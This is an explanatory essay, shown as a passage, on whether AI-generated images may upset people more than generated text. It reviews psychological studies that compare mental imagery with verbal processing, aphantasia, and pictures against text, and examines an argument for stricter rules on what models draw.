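# Why visual generation may carry different emotional risks than text generation

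## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI models that answer in writing can now also generate pictures. If a user asks such a model to describe the aftermath of a car crash, it writes about a car on its roof, glass across both lanes, and a woman lying on the verge with a coat over her legs. If the user asks it to draw the same scene, the picture has to show details that the text left open, such as the woman's face and the colour and extent of her injuries.

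The idea that pictures are more likely than text to upset people has some basis in psychological research, and it would be a reason for developers to be stricter about what their models draw than about what they write. But much of that research compares people who picture an upsetting event in their minds with people who think about the same event in words. The main difficulty is determining whether it applies to pictures on a screen, and the vocabulary makes this problem easy to miss.

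### Imagining, thinking in words, and measuring the difference

Mental imagery is seeing, hearing or feeling something in the mind when it isn't present to the senses. Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), in *Mental Imagery*, define it as representations of sensory information, and the accompanying experience, "without a direct external stimulus". Someone who shuts their eyes and pictures an overturned car has a mental image, and so does someone who imagines the sound of its brakes. Imagery can also be involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, by Bence Nanay, includes flashbacks and annoying tunes that won't go away.

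Verbal processing is thinking about the meaning of an event in words, without picturing it. A listener who hears that a car rolled twice and the driver died may think "she can't have been wearing a seat belt" or "someone will have to tell her family" without picturing anything. *Mental imagery and emotion* (Holmes and Mathews, 2005) did much to establish the contrast with mental imagery. All its volunteers heard descriptions of unpleasant events, but some pictured each event as they listened and others concentrated on what the words meant.

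One measure used in such work is state anxiety, which is how anxious a person feels at the moment rather than in general. A usually calm driver who has just seen a crash, for example, may have high state anxiety. In the *State Trait Anxiety Inventory*, a common questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I feel calm" and "I am tense" by how they feel right then. There are 20 such statements, each scored from 1 to 4, according to the University of Wisconsin's *State/Trait Anxiety Inventory* scoring notes. Scores on the calm items are reversed so that a higher total means more anxiety, and totals range from 20 to 80.

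To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them to an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one group averages 48 on the anxiety scale and another 43, and that the standard deviation within each group is 10. Then

d = (48 − 43) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random member of the more anxious group has about a 64% chance of scoring above a random member of the other, so the two groups overlap a great deal. A gap of only 2 points also gives a d of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 4, so we can't tell from d alone whether a difference matters to anyone.

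The last term, "output policy", comes from the companies and means the set of rules on what a model may produce, for whom and in what form. For example, a developer might let its model describe the crash victim's injuries to an adult novelist, draw the scene for the same novelist only from a distance, and refuse both requests from a child. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes such rules, which govern the model's behaviour, from usage policies, which govern what people may do with the model.

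### Three things called an image

A picture on a screen exists outside the viewer, so several people can look at it together and anyone can delete it. A mental image is private to the person who forms it, whether from a picture, a paragraph or nothing in particular.

An intrusive memory is a memory of an upsetting event that comes to mind involuntarily. Emily Holmes's research group, in *What are Intrusive Memories?*, likens these memories to brief pictures in the mind's eye, usually with strong emotion attached. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps re-experiencing the moment a red car hit a child on the pavement. Most intrusive memories are therefore a kind of mental image. They may also come as sounds or smells.

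One of the three can lead to another. The summary of Blackwell's *Emotional Mental Imagery* (2020) describes an everyday case in which an unpleasant image from last night's television suddenly comes to mind and brings sadness or disgust. Here a picture on a screen has led to an unbidden mental image. A paragraph of text might do the same, starting from the mental picture the reader forms while reading. We need evidence to know how often each medium does this, and the word "image" obscures the question because it covers both what is on the screen and what later comes to mind.

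Psychologists also speak of picture-like and language-like formats of thought, which can be confused with the medium on the screen. Format in this sense describes how a person represents something mentally, and the medium does not determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the general idea with a red apple on a green table, which a picture and a sentence can each represent in their own way. Someone who reads the sentence may well go on to visualize the apple, while someone who looks at the picture may think about it in words.

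### Distress, lasting harm and offence

Brief distress includes feeling shaky for ten minutes after seeing a drawing of a crash and then carrying on as normal, or sleeping badly that night. Psychiatry treats even much stronger short reactions as normal. *Diagnosis and classification of disorders specifically associated with stress* (Maercker, Brewin and colleagues, 2013) proposed that the World Health Organization's disease classification should not count an "acute stress reaction" as a disorder. The symptoms of this reaction appear within hours or days of an overwhelming event and typically begin to subside within a week.

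Lasting harm continues for longer and disrupts more of a person's life. The best-defined case is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition that follows trauma and whose symptoms include unwanted memories, avoidance and constant alertness. The person who saw the red car may start to avoid cars, children and even walking down a street. The US health agency SAMHSA reprints the American Psychiatric Association's criteria in *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014). The symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment, so an occasional intrusive memory falls well short of PTSD.

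Most people who experience traumatic events do not develop PTSD. The Pan American Health Organization's *Post-traumatic stress disorder* estimates that about 70% of people experience a potentially traumatic event in their lifetime and that 5.6% of those develop PTSD, or 3.9% of the world's population. The rate after violent conflict or war is 15.3%. These figures cover wars, assaults and accidents that people lived through or witnessed, and don't measure the effects of pictures.

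Under the American criteria for PTSD, repeated or extreme exposure to the details of a trauma can qualify someone for the diagnosis, but exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count unless it is part of the person's work. A user who is badly shaken by a generated crash scene therefore cannot be diagnosed with PTSD on that basis alone, whatever the symptoms. An employee who reviews such scenes all day might qualify, but even that is unclear when the crash never happened, since the criteria require exposure to "actual or threatened" death, injury or sexual violence.

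The clause limits who can be diagnosed and isn't evidence that pictures are harmless. That limit has changed before. Maercker and colleagues recount that an earlier edition of the American manual allowed the diagnosis for people who saw an event on television, and critics objected that this diluted the diagnosis and treated normal stress as a medical matter. The exclusion also doesn't matter for people who already have PTSD, because one of its symptoms is distress at things that resemble the original event. For a crash survivor, those things include a drawing of a crash and perhaps a paragraph about one.

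Offence is also separate from being upset. To be offended is to judge that something should not have been made or shown, and a person can reach that judgement calmly, for example about a joke at the victim's expense. A reader may also find a news photograph of the crash very upsetting and still think the editor was right to print it. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list "real-world harm or offense" together as things to avoid, but the two require different evidence. A count of complaints about generated pictures would mix them together and miss people who were upset and told nobody.

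### Who may be affected

The person most obviously at risk is the one who asks for the picture. That person chooses the subject and knows roughly what to expect, but the model supplies the details. A novelist who types "aftermath of a crash" may expect twisted metal and get a body. Some people want to be disturbed, or want to disturb others for a good reason, as the designer of a road-safety poster does.

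The medium seems to matter for someone who comes across the paragraph or the drawing later, in a feed or a forwarded message, without having chosen to see it. They can stop reading the paragraph after the first clause, but they have probably taken in most of the drawing before deciding to look away.

The person depicted may be the victim of a real crash, or someone whose name or photograph a user put into the request. Seeing a picture of themselves dead at the roadside could frighten or humiliate them, but they may be wronged even if they never see it. The case for protecting them rests on consent and reputation, not on whether pictures upset viewers more than prose does, so experiments on imagery have little bearing on it.

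Finally, there is the worker who reviews the output, either a moderator who handles reports or a tester who checks what a new model will draw. This worker sees many such pictures and cannot easily skip the bad ones. An output policy also affects this worker uniquely, because someone has to look at the forbidden pictures to enforce it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating pictures more strictly than text can be laid out as follows.

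1. Imagining an upsetting event arouses more emotion than thinking about it in words.
2. So seeing a picture of the event arouses more emotion than reading about it.
3. Pictures leave more intrusive memories than text does.
4. Pictures made by models act on people as other pictures do.
5. The difference is large enough that visual output needs its own rules.

Premise 3 needs separate support, since what upsets people most at the time may not be what they keep remembering later. Premise 4 could fail if viewers are less affected by scenes they know are invented, or if generated images affect them more because a model can depict things no photographer would have encountered. Premise 5 is partly a value judgement. Someone could accept the first four premises and still think the gap is too small to justify refusing legitimate requests, or that a single rule about severity would be enough for both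 media. Google's rule on gore, for example, already covers outputs that "describe or depict" it.

The word "so" in premise 2 claims more than premise 1 can give. Premise 1 compares two ways of dealing with the same words. Premise 2 compares words with pictures and leaves people free to deal with either as they like. To see the gap, let V be the average anxiety of people who think about a description verbally, M that of people who imagine it, and P that of people who look at a picture of it. Ordinary readers have no instructions, and some share of them, q, will imagine the scene anyway. Their average is then roughly

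R = qM + (1 − q)V.

Premise 1 states that M is greater than V. Premise 2 states that P is greater than R. Nothing in premise 1 mentions P. With invented scores of V = 40 and M = 48, and three readers in four imagining the scene, R comes to 46. If people who see the picture average 44, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. (The sum treats imagining as all or nothing, whereas real readers picture things more or less vividly, but a finer scale would not close the gap.)

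The share q may well be high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dual coding theory, which holds that language evokes mental imagery, and that concrete words evoke more definite imagery than abstract ones. An account of a crash uses concrete words such as "glass", "verge" and "coat". But people with aphantasia, who have little or no voluntary imagery, may read the same account and picture nothing.

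The inference would work with an extra premise, that seeing a thing arouses at least as much emotion as imagining it. Then P is at least M, M is greater than R so long as some readers do not imagine the scene, and premise 2 follows. The extra premise has some appeal, because Pearson and colleagues conclude that visual imagery works like a weak form of perception, and one might expect the stronger form to arouse more emotion. But they mean weak as a sensory signal, and a faint image can still be very upsetting. Holmes and Mathews, in *Mental imagery in emotion and emotional disorders* (2010), write that one way imagery can evoke emotion is by making contact with memories of emotional episodes in a person's own past. A reader of the paragraph can imagine the crash on their own route to work and the woman on the verge as their sister, whereas the model's drawing shows a stranger on an unfamiliar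 road.

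## Imagining an event compared with thinking about it in words

Therapists used mental images to arouse fear well before anyone had properly tested premise 1. A patient afraid of spiders would imagine one repeatedly until the fear wore off, which only works if the imagined spider is frightening at first. In the late 1970s the psychologist Peter Lang proposed a theory of why imagining a feared thing arouses fear. *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality* (Ji, Burnett Heyes and colleagues, 2016) explains the theory and reviews the research that followed.

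According to Lang, memory connects what a spider looks like, what it means (it may bite), how the body reacts (a racing heart) and what the muscles prepare to do (run) in one network. Meeting a spider activates this network. Imagining one also activates it, including the racing heart, because the imagined spider looks like a real one. Lang held that only imagery, not verbal thought, can set off the bodily part of the network. Picturing a car crash should therefore raise a person's pulse, while thinking the words "the car rolled twice" should not.

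### Heart rate and the blink reflex

Lang's group tested the idea with fearful and neutral sentences that volunteers had memorized. The volunteers either imagined what a sentence described or repeated it silently without picturing anything. Their hearts sped up and stayed faster when they imagined the fearful sentences, but not when they repeated them. A similar experiment measured how hard people blink at a sudden noise, a reflex that grows stronger with fear. Fearful sentences strengthened the blink more than neutral ones did, and the difference was larger when people imagined the sentences than when they repeated them or relaxed and ignored them.

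Ji and colleagues see several problems with the heart-rate comparison. In one of the main experiments, the volunteers reported their feelings only after imagining, so nobody knows how they felt after repeating. Everyone had also memorised the words beforehand, so the imagery condition added images to the words instead of replacing them. The most serious problem is that a person can repeat "the car rolled twice" without understanding it, as if it were a phone number, but has to work out what happened in order to imagine the scene. The faster pulse might come from understanding the meaning, with or without an image.

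Lang's claim that only imagery affects the body was also too strong. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which worry, a more verbal form of thinking, also affected the heart and circulation. This doesn't refute Premise 1, which requires only a difference in degree. But a fair test of the premise requires a verbal group that also thinks about what the words mean.

### The 2005 experiments

Holmes and Mathews gave their verbal group that task in *Mental imagery and emotion*. This group and an imagery group listened to the same 100 short descriptions of everyday situations, each ambiguous at first and unpleasant by the end. In one, the fire alarm goes off at work, and you run to the exit and find that it is not a drill.

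*Positive Interpretation Training* (Holmes, Mathews and colleagues, 2006) describes the instructions for a follow-up that used a similar method. The volunteers first practised on the act of cutting a lemon. The imagery group then imagined four neutral events happening to them and described their images aloud, while the verbal group practised concentrating on the words and their meaning. After each of the 100 descriptions, the imagery group rated how vividly they had imagined it and the verbal group rated how hard it was to understand.

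In the first 2005 experiment, state anxiety rose by an average of 7.3 points in the imagery group and 1.9 in the verbal group, on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. For the second experiment, Holmes and Mathews added benign descriptions that differed from the unpleasant ones only in the last word, which made four groups. With unpleasant endings, anxiety rose by 5.67 points after imagery and 1.55 after verbal processing. With benign endings, imagery did not reduce anxiety significantly more than verbal processing did, possibly because the questionnaire was not designed to measure pleasant feelings and many of the benign endings were merely not bad.

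The groups therefore differed by about 5.4 and 4.1 points. A five-point gap would result if the imagery group moved one step, say from "not at all" tense to "somewhat" tense, on five more of the 20 statements than the verbal group did. The difference is noticeable but not dramatic, and it took 100 unpleasant descriptions to produce. (In the 2006 follow-up, each recording lasted 10 to 13 seconds, or about 20 minutes in total.) A user who reads one paragraph about a crash is exposed to much less unpleasant material.

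Holmes and Mathews also tested whether the effect carried over to new material. They played further descriptions that hinted at a bad outcome without stating it, such as a safety film in which the camera moves in on the arm of someone using a saw. In the first experiment, the imagery group rated these as more emotional than the verbal group did. In the second, the volunteers spent ten minutes answering questions about a home-improvement manual before they heard the new descriptions, and the two groups' ratings no longer differed. The imagery group in the first experiment may still have been anxious when it gave its ratings. Holmes and colleagues later suggested another explanation, that the verbal task in the second experiment had broken the habit of imagining.

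### Happy endings and a puzzling verbal group

The 2006 follow-up had 13 people in each group and used 100 descriptions that ended well. The imagery group's score on a positive mood questionnaire rose by 7.2 points, and the verbal group's fell by 6.1. State anxiety fell by 4.4 points in the imagery group and rose by 3.4 in the verbal group, though neither change was statistically reliable on its own.

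Surprisingly, the verbal group felt worse after 100 descriptions that ended happily, so part of the gap between the groups came from that decline and not from imagery making people feel better. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the task may have been arduous without pleasant images to offset the effort. They also note that half the descriptions began with a hint of something bad, which focusing closely on the words may have brought out. With unpleasant descriptions, the bias would run the other way, because a tedious verbal task would raise the verbal group's anxiety and make the extra effect of imagery look smaller than it is.

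The effect size in the follow-up also depends heavily on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. Dividing the 7.8-point gap in anxiety by the standard deviation of the changes in anxiety gives a d of 1.06, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the starting scores, about 13 points, gives a d of only 0.6, because people differed more in how anxious they were at the start than in how much the task changed their anxiety.

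### Joining a picture and a word

All of these volunteers received words, so the imagery group had the event in two forms, words and an image, while the verbal group had only the words. Two forms might arouse more emotion than one, whatever the forms are. Holmes, Mathews and colleagues (2008), in *The causal effect of mental imagery on emotion assessed using picture-word cues*, addressed this problem by giving everyone a picture and a word together. The word made the meaning negative or benign. For example, a picture of a person in a lake might come with the word "sink" or "swim".

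In the first experiment, people combined the picture and the word however they wished. In the second, Holmes and colleagues asked some participants to form a sentence and others to form a mental image. Emotional responses were stronger after imagery in both experiments. Ji and colleagues report that, in the instructed groups, negative pairs raised anxiety by 7.06 points after imagery and 2.43 after sentences. With benign pairs, anxiety rose by 1.0 point after sentences but fell by 3.81 after imagery, a calming effect that the 2005 experiments had not found.

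This is the strongest of the early results. Both groups started with the same mix of pictures and words, so the difference can't be explained by one group receiving material in more forms. The second experiment also told participants whether to use images or words, so its result can't be explained by emotional people preferring to think in images. That explanation remains possible for the first experiment.

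### Narrated and imagined memories

The experiments so far used invented events. *Tell me all about it* (Andrade, IJdema and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same holds for events that people have lived through. In its first experiment, 36 psychology students each chose three memories of being scared, distressed or unhappy. Half described each memory into a voice recorder for a minute, aiming for a complete and accurate account. The others relived it silently, as vividly as they could. After each memory, all the students rated how emotional they felt, from 0 for neutral to 10 for "as bad as if it was happening right now".

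The average was 7.0 for imagined memories and 5.3 for narrated ones (d = 0.62). The gap was wider in a second experiment with 32 students, at 7.2 against 4.7, and the pattern was the same for happy memories in a third experiment with 41 students. Across all three experiments, the averages were 7.2 and 5.3 (d = 0.78).

But the other measures showed no clear difference between imagining and narrating. The students filled in a mood questionnaire before and after the session. Recalling bad memories worsened everyone's mood, and the pooled data did not support the idea that imagining worsened it more than narrating did. A day later, the students in the second and third experiments recalled each memory again for ten seconds in their usual way, and the two groups rated the memories as about equally emotional. There was also no good evidence that imagined memories had come to mind more often in the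 meantime. In the second experiment, the narrated ones came to mind slightly more often, but the difference was too uncertain to mean much.

So imagining a bad memory is more unpleasant in the moment than talking about it, but it doesn't leave a person in a worse mood afterward. Brief unpleasantness is a much weaker reason for restricting pictures than a bad mood that lasts for hours.

### Where the effect fails to appear

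Blackwell writes in *Emotional Mental Imagery* that the 2005 result has since held up for negative and positive material and with several methods. In one such study, described by Ji and colleagues, researchers tried to make people sad after they had either imagined positive events or thought about them verbally. Positive-mood scores fell by 4.9 points in the imagery group and 10.9 points in the verbal group. The replications are not very independent, because Holmes is an author of two of the three papers Blackwell names.

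Several studies did not find this effect. In *Engaging in imagery versus verbal processing of worry* (2010), people who worry a great deal worried for a period either in images or in words, and their anxiety rose sharply by about the same amount in both groups. In *Verbal worry facilitates attention to threat in high-worriers* (2014), average anxiety ratings rose from 5.8 to 7.2, with no difference between worrying in images and in words. According to Neuroscience News' *Focusing on Mental Imagery Helps Teens Break Free From Negativity*, researchers made teenagers feel excluded in an online game, and the teenagers felt about equally bad whether they dwelt on it in images or in words.

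Results with memories are similar. In *Rethinking a Negative Event*, Slofstra, Eisma and colleagues (2017) compared recalling a bad memory as an image, as a concrete verbal account of what happened, and as abstract verbal reflection. They expected imagery to affect mood the most, but Andrade and colleagues report that no clear difference emerged.

Most of the successes therefore come from new events that researchers supplied, while most of the failures come from people's own worries, memories and recent experiences. Andrade and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because a new event exists in the mind only in the form in which the person has just processed it. An old memory is already linked to many others, in images as well as words, and these links may keep mood steady however the person recalls it.

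If that is right, premise 1 is better supported for most users than for the most vulnerable ones. A description of an invented crash is new material for most people, like the fire alarm at work. But it may remind someone who has survived a crash of the real one, and thinking in words may then offer less protection. None of these studies tested that directly.

Pooling the results of studies that directly compare imagery with verbal processing would help settle how large the effect is, but no meta-analysis seems to have done this. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar subject, but it instead pools changes in mood from before to after people recall personal memories.

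### Three routes from imagery to emotion

In *Mental imagery in emotion and emotional disorders*, Holmes and Mathews propose three ways imagery could arouse emotion, all of which could operate at once.

One possible explanation is direct access. Some emotional systems in the brain respond to sensory signals, and a mental image may act on them much as a sight or sound does. Brain scans give this some support. Ji and colleagues describe a study in which the left amygdala, part of the brain's emotional circuitry, was about as active when people imagined emotional faces as when they looked at them. But none of the scanning studies in their review had people think about the same faces or events in words, so we can't conclude from them that imagery has better access than words.

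Another possible explanation is that imagining a scene uses many of the same processes as seeing it, so people may respond as if the event were happening. This is close to Lang's view. Pearson and colleagues add that people rate mental images as more "real" than verbal thoughts with similar content. If this explanation is right, people with more vivid imagery should react more strongly, and there is some evidence that they do. When volunteers imagined frightening or action-filled scenes, their breathing changed in a way that suggests hyperventilation, and the change was larger in those who were better at forming images. For the same reason, people with aphantasia should react less to a written description.

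Making a mental image less vivid should also weaken the emotion it evokes. Ji and colleagues review experiments in which people recall a distressing memory while moving their eyes from side to side, a task that competes with imagery for mental resources. The memory becomes less vivid and less upsetting. In a group of PTSD patients, distress was lowest with eye movements, higher with counting aloud and highest with no second task. Since counting also helped, part of the benefit may come from doing any demanding task.

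The remaining route is through emotional memories. In the picture-word study, some additional volunteers described their images or sentences aloud. Independent raters judged that the images were closer to memories than the sentences were and involved more sensations and specific events. Someone who imagines the person in the lake may be drawing on a memory of nearly drowning. The ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it, because images might resemble memories without getting their emotional force from them.

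Imagining a scene overlaps with perceiving it, which suggests that a picture on a screen would upset people at least as much as imagining the scene. But imagining also draws on people's own memories, which suggests that a picture might upset them less.

The emotional effect of an image also depends on the perspective from which a person imagines it, and people who see themselves from outside tend to feel less. *They flash upon that inward eye* (Holmes, James and colleagues, 2011) reports that imagining positive scenes through one's own eyes was important to the success of the training. The descriptions used by Holmes and Mathews (2005) put the listener inside the event ("You are at work"), but people reading about a stranger lying beside a road may imagine the scene as onlookers and respond less strongly than those listeners did.

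### Expectations, distance and self-report

Volunteers may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. At the end of the 2006 follow-up, participants predicted how each task would change people's feelings, on a scale from −10 to +10. They expected imagery to have the larger effect, giving it an average of 3.5, compared with 0.9 for verbal processing. These predictions did not reliably match the changes in their own mood, but a study with 13 people per group could easily miss a moderate link, and Holmes and colleagues accept that expectations may have had some influence.

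Andrade and colleagues have a better reply, because students in their second experiment expected narrating and imagining to increase negative feelings by similar amounts, yet their ratings still differed. But their procedure has a related weakness. They asked the imagery group to focus on feelings and sensations, and the top of the rating scale described the memory as if it were happening again. Students who had just tried to relive an event might choose a high number because it fit the instructions.

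Another possibility is that verbal instructions reduce emotion, rather than imagery increasing it. Concentrating on the wording of a sentence takes effort, and may distract people from the event or make it feel more distant. Speaking aloud could do the same. If so, the verbal group is calmer than an ordinary reader would be, and the experiments exaggerate what imagery adds to normal reading. In *Tell me all about it*, the students recalled their memories in their usual way a day later, and their ratings were as low as those for narration or lower. This suggests that imagery had raised emotion above its normal level. But they had ten seconds for this, compared with a minute the day before, and may not have had time to become upset. Andrade and colleagues call for a proper comparison with normal recall.

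The verbal groups probably used some imagery too. In the 2006 follow-up, people rated their use of imagery on a nine-point scale. The imagery group averaged 7.8 and the verbal group 4.8, so people who were trying to attend to words still pictured a good deal. This would make the measured gap between imagining an event and thinking about it in words too small. It also suggests that ordinary readers, who aren't trying to avoid images, picture much of what they read.

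Finally, most of the evidence consists of people's own reports. *Spontaneous cognition in dysphoria* (2018) says that imagery tends to evoke more emotion than verbal thought "at least at subjective levels". Heart-rate and blink responses are harder to fake, but the experiments that measured them compared imagining with mere repetition. Self-report is less of a weakness for a policy meant to spare people distress, since how upset a person feels is what the policy is meant to change. But self-reports are also the measure most open to influence from people's expectations.

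### What the experiments varied

Premise 1 is probably true for new events that someone else describes, at least while people are imagining them and shortly afterwards. But the researchers varied what people did with the material, not the medium in which they received it. Everyone in the 2005 experiments listened to spoken descriptions, and everyone in the 2022 experiments worked from their own memories.

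Everyone in the picture-word study looked at pictures, but anxiety rose only about a third as much in those who combined the negative pairs into sentences as in those who turned them into mental images. Showing someone a picture on a screen therefore does not guarantee that they will process it as imagery.

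## Looking at a picture compared with reading a description

Some of the best evidence on how text frightens people comes from readers who cannot picture what they read. Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, compared 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with ordinary imagery. They recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant, as both groups read frightening stories and looked at frightening photographs.

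In the experiment described in Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare*, each participant sat alone in the dark while a story appeared on a screen. One story put the reader in the sea off a beach, then had something dark flash in the distant waves and people on the beach start pointing. As the stories went on, skin conductance rose in people with ordinary imagery but barely changed in people with aphantasia. Photographs, including one of a corpse, produced no reliable difference between the groups.

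The two groups responded similarly to the photographs, so a general lack of emotion is unlikely to explain the flat response to the stories. Wicken and colleagues attribute that response to a lack of mental imagery. If they are right, a frightening text scares readers largely through the images they form in their minds, which a photograph doesn't require.

### From aphantasia to ordinary readers

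Most readers can picture what a text describes, so the fact that text requires this extra step doesn't show that pictures upset people more. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) cites research in which 0.8% of people had no visual imagery at all and 3.9% had none or only dim and vague imagery. Everyone else could picture the stories, and their skin conductance rose as a result.

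The study supports the claim that people who imagine what a description says respond more strongly than people who only think about it. It also suggests that the response to a picture doesn't depend much on the viewer's imagery. It doesn't establish that people respond more strongly to a picture than ordinary readers, on average, respond to a description. That would require comparing how people with ordinary imagery respond to a story and to a picture of the same event, and the study used different events, such as a suspected shark in a story and a corpse in a picture.

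Premise 2 looks much stronger for people with aphantasia. They may stay fairly calm when reading a model's description of a crash, but react as anyone else would to its drawing of the same crash.

The experiment also has limitations. The Neurocritic's *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia* (2020), a blog post on an early version of the paper, points out that skin conductance varied a great deal while people looked at the photographs. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The groups also differed in average age, at 33.7 and 23.0 years. Wicken and colleagues describe the task as reading and imagining the stories, which may be more than someone does when skimming a chatbot's answer.

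According to Jin and colleagues, people with stronger mental imagery feel more empathy than others when they read a description of someone, but not when they see a picture. In *The heart's eye* (2025), people imagined romantic scenes. Heart rate rose by 5.2 beats a minute in people with vivid imagery and by 1.8 in people with aphantasia, from about the same resting rate, so people without imagery still seem to respond a little.

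### Words, sentences and passages against pictures

The simplest direct comparisons compare pictures with single words. In *Event-related brain responses to emotional words, pictures, and faces* (Bayer and Schacht, 2014), people rated how arousing they found each item on a scale from 0 to 4. Negative pictures averaged 2.6 and negative words 2.1, while ratings for positive and neutral pictures and words did not reliably differ. The result for negative items fits premise 2, but it may come from the amount of detail rather than the medium, because a photograph of a corpse shows a particular body and its injuries, and the word "corpse" does not.

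*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (2018) describes an experiment that used words and pictures rated as equally unpleasant and equally arousing, and still found stronger facial muscle responses to the pictures. It also reports that emotional pictures strongly activate the amygdala, while words activate it much more weakly unless they are highly charged or the recording is unusually sensitive.

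Pictures may therefore affect the body in ways that ratings miss. Another possibility, which nobody seems to have ruled out, is that people judged each word against other words, because the ratings came from separate collections of words and pictures. A word that is highly arousing compared with other words could then get the same score as a more arousing picture. Under either explanation, equal ratings don't guarantee that a word and a picture are equivalent.

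Usée, Jacobs and Lüdtke (2020), in *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights*, came closer to matching the content of the pictures and text. They used 40 photographs, half positive and half negative, and wrote a passage of 85 to 96 words about each. All 42 participants saw the photographs and read the passages, then rated each one from 1 to 9 for how negative or positive it was and how calming or exciting it was.

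The negative passages averaged 2.05 and the negative photographs 2.20, where lower scores are more negative. This is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts, though the difference, while reliable, was tiny (d ≈ 0.14). Average arousal was almost identical, at 6.45 for passages and 6.42 for photographs.

The photographs and passages still did not match perfectly. One photograph showed an injured fawn, and its passage explained that a wolf had torn flesh from the fawn's leg, then left to kill the fawn's mother. A photograph can show the wound but not that sequence of events. The passages also addressed the reader as "you", and Usée and colleagues had revised or dropped the weaker ones after a trial run.

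Participants also saw each photograph for only three seconds but read at their own pace, which works out to about 15 seconds for a typical negative passage. Usée and colleagues doubt that the difference in time explains the result, but they did not test a longer viewing time. They also asked participants to rate the text or picture, not their own feelings. Someone can judge a passage about a dying fawn to be very negative without being very upset by it.

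*Can situations awaken emotions?* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reported an even larger advantage for text. Thirty students gave frightening sentences an average arousal rating of 7.74 out of 9 and frightening pictures 6.04. But the pictures were all posed faces, which showed fear without showing its cause, while the sentences described situations that other students had said would frighten them, such as waking late at night and looking into a dark room. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about how a sentence and a picture of the same scene would compare.

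Research on cigarette packets found the opposite on a much larger scale. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Picture warnings aroused more negative emotion, such as fear and disgust, than text-only warnings, and they attracted and held attention better.

The packets are a good guide to what happens when a chatbot illustrates its own answer. The picture warnings could include text too, so the comparison is partly between words alone and words with a picture. But health warnings are only a few words long, and the wording could differ between the two versions. The research shows that a frightening picture adds something to a short, dry warning. It would be more surprising if a picture had a stronger effect than a full description.

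How well the text is written may matter as much as the medium. In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), Dawtry and colleagues note that the third-person accounts typical of research on victims are rather abstract and unemotional. The passages in the study by Usée and colleagues were concrete, personal and tested for their emotional effect. If a developer compared its model's pictures with flat summaries of the same events, the pictures would probably seem riskier than if it compared them with the model's best fiction.

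### Heard, filmed and still

People spend longer with a story than with a photograph or a single passage. *Engagement in video and audio narratives* (Richardson, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) used scenes from eight well-known stories, including one from *Game of Thrones* in which a girl witnesses her father's beheading. In the study, 102 people heard four scenes as audiobooks and watched four as film or television adaptations.

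People rated the videos about 15% more engaging on average, but their heart rate was about two beats a minute higher during the audiobooks, and their skin conductance was higher too. Richardson and colleagues found no strong evidence that people had simply fidgeted more while listening.

This looks like a conflict between what people felt and how their bodies responded, but neither measure was of distress. The questionnaire asked about attention, understanding the story, closeness to the characters and a sense of being there. Heart rate can rise with mental effort as well as emotion. The scenes covered the same events, but the audiobooks averaged 398 seconds against 295 for the videos and included thoughts that a camera can't record. (Some of the authors worked for Audible, which sells audiobooks.)

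Abdelrahman, Melcher and Ripollés (2025), in *Seeing Is Feeling*, ran a similar comparison with 25 people with aphantasia and 25 others. Only people with ordinary imagery had a higher heart rate while listening. Abdelrahman and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the effort of forming images. If so, the audiobooks may have taken more effort without being more upsetting. Both groups again found video more engaging.

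The evidence on moving and still pictures depends on what researchers compare. Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion Elicitation*, found that film clips were less arousing than photographs and worse at producing negative feelings, though they had expected the clips to do at least as well. They showed students a six-second clip, one photograph for six seconds, or three photographs for two seconds each.

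Uhrig and colleagues matched the clips and photographs for length but not for content. The clips came from mainstream fiction films, including one from *Saving Private Ryan* of a soldier bleeding from the abdomen, while the photographs came from a standard research collection. People who recognize the film know that the soldier is an actor. Six seconds may also be too short for a scene to have its usual effect, though the researchers did not test longer clips.

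Movement seems to increase emotion when the content stays the same. Dawtry and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving versions of the same material produced stronger reported emotion, skin conductance and heart-rate responses than still versions. This experiment is probably the better guide to what happens when a model animates a still picture, because the subject stays the same. Dawtry and colleagues also cite studies in which video produced stronger reported emotion than the same information in text.

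### Imagining a threat and looking at it

In an experiment on learned fear, people sweated much more when they imagined a threat than when they looked at it (d = 1.10). This was the third of three experiments in *Fear in the Theater of the Mind* (Burleigh, Jiang and Greening, 2022). On its face, the result counts against premise 2.

The threat was a pattern of stripes. The 26 participants sometimes saw it on a screen and sometimes heard an instruction to imagine it. They received an electric shock on half of the trials in which they imagined the stripes, but never while looking at them. They had set the shock beforehand to be uncomfortable but not painful. Burleigh and colleagues compared skin responses on the trials without shocks.

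The participants had good reason to be more nervous when imagining the pattern, since only imagining it brought shocks. But they also sweated more when imagining a second pattern, which never came with a shock, than when seeing it (d = 0.92). Much of the difference therefore seems to come from something other than the threat, possibly the effort of forming an image, the spoken instruction (which only the imagining trials had), or general nervousness about being told to imagine anything.

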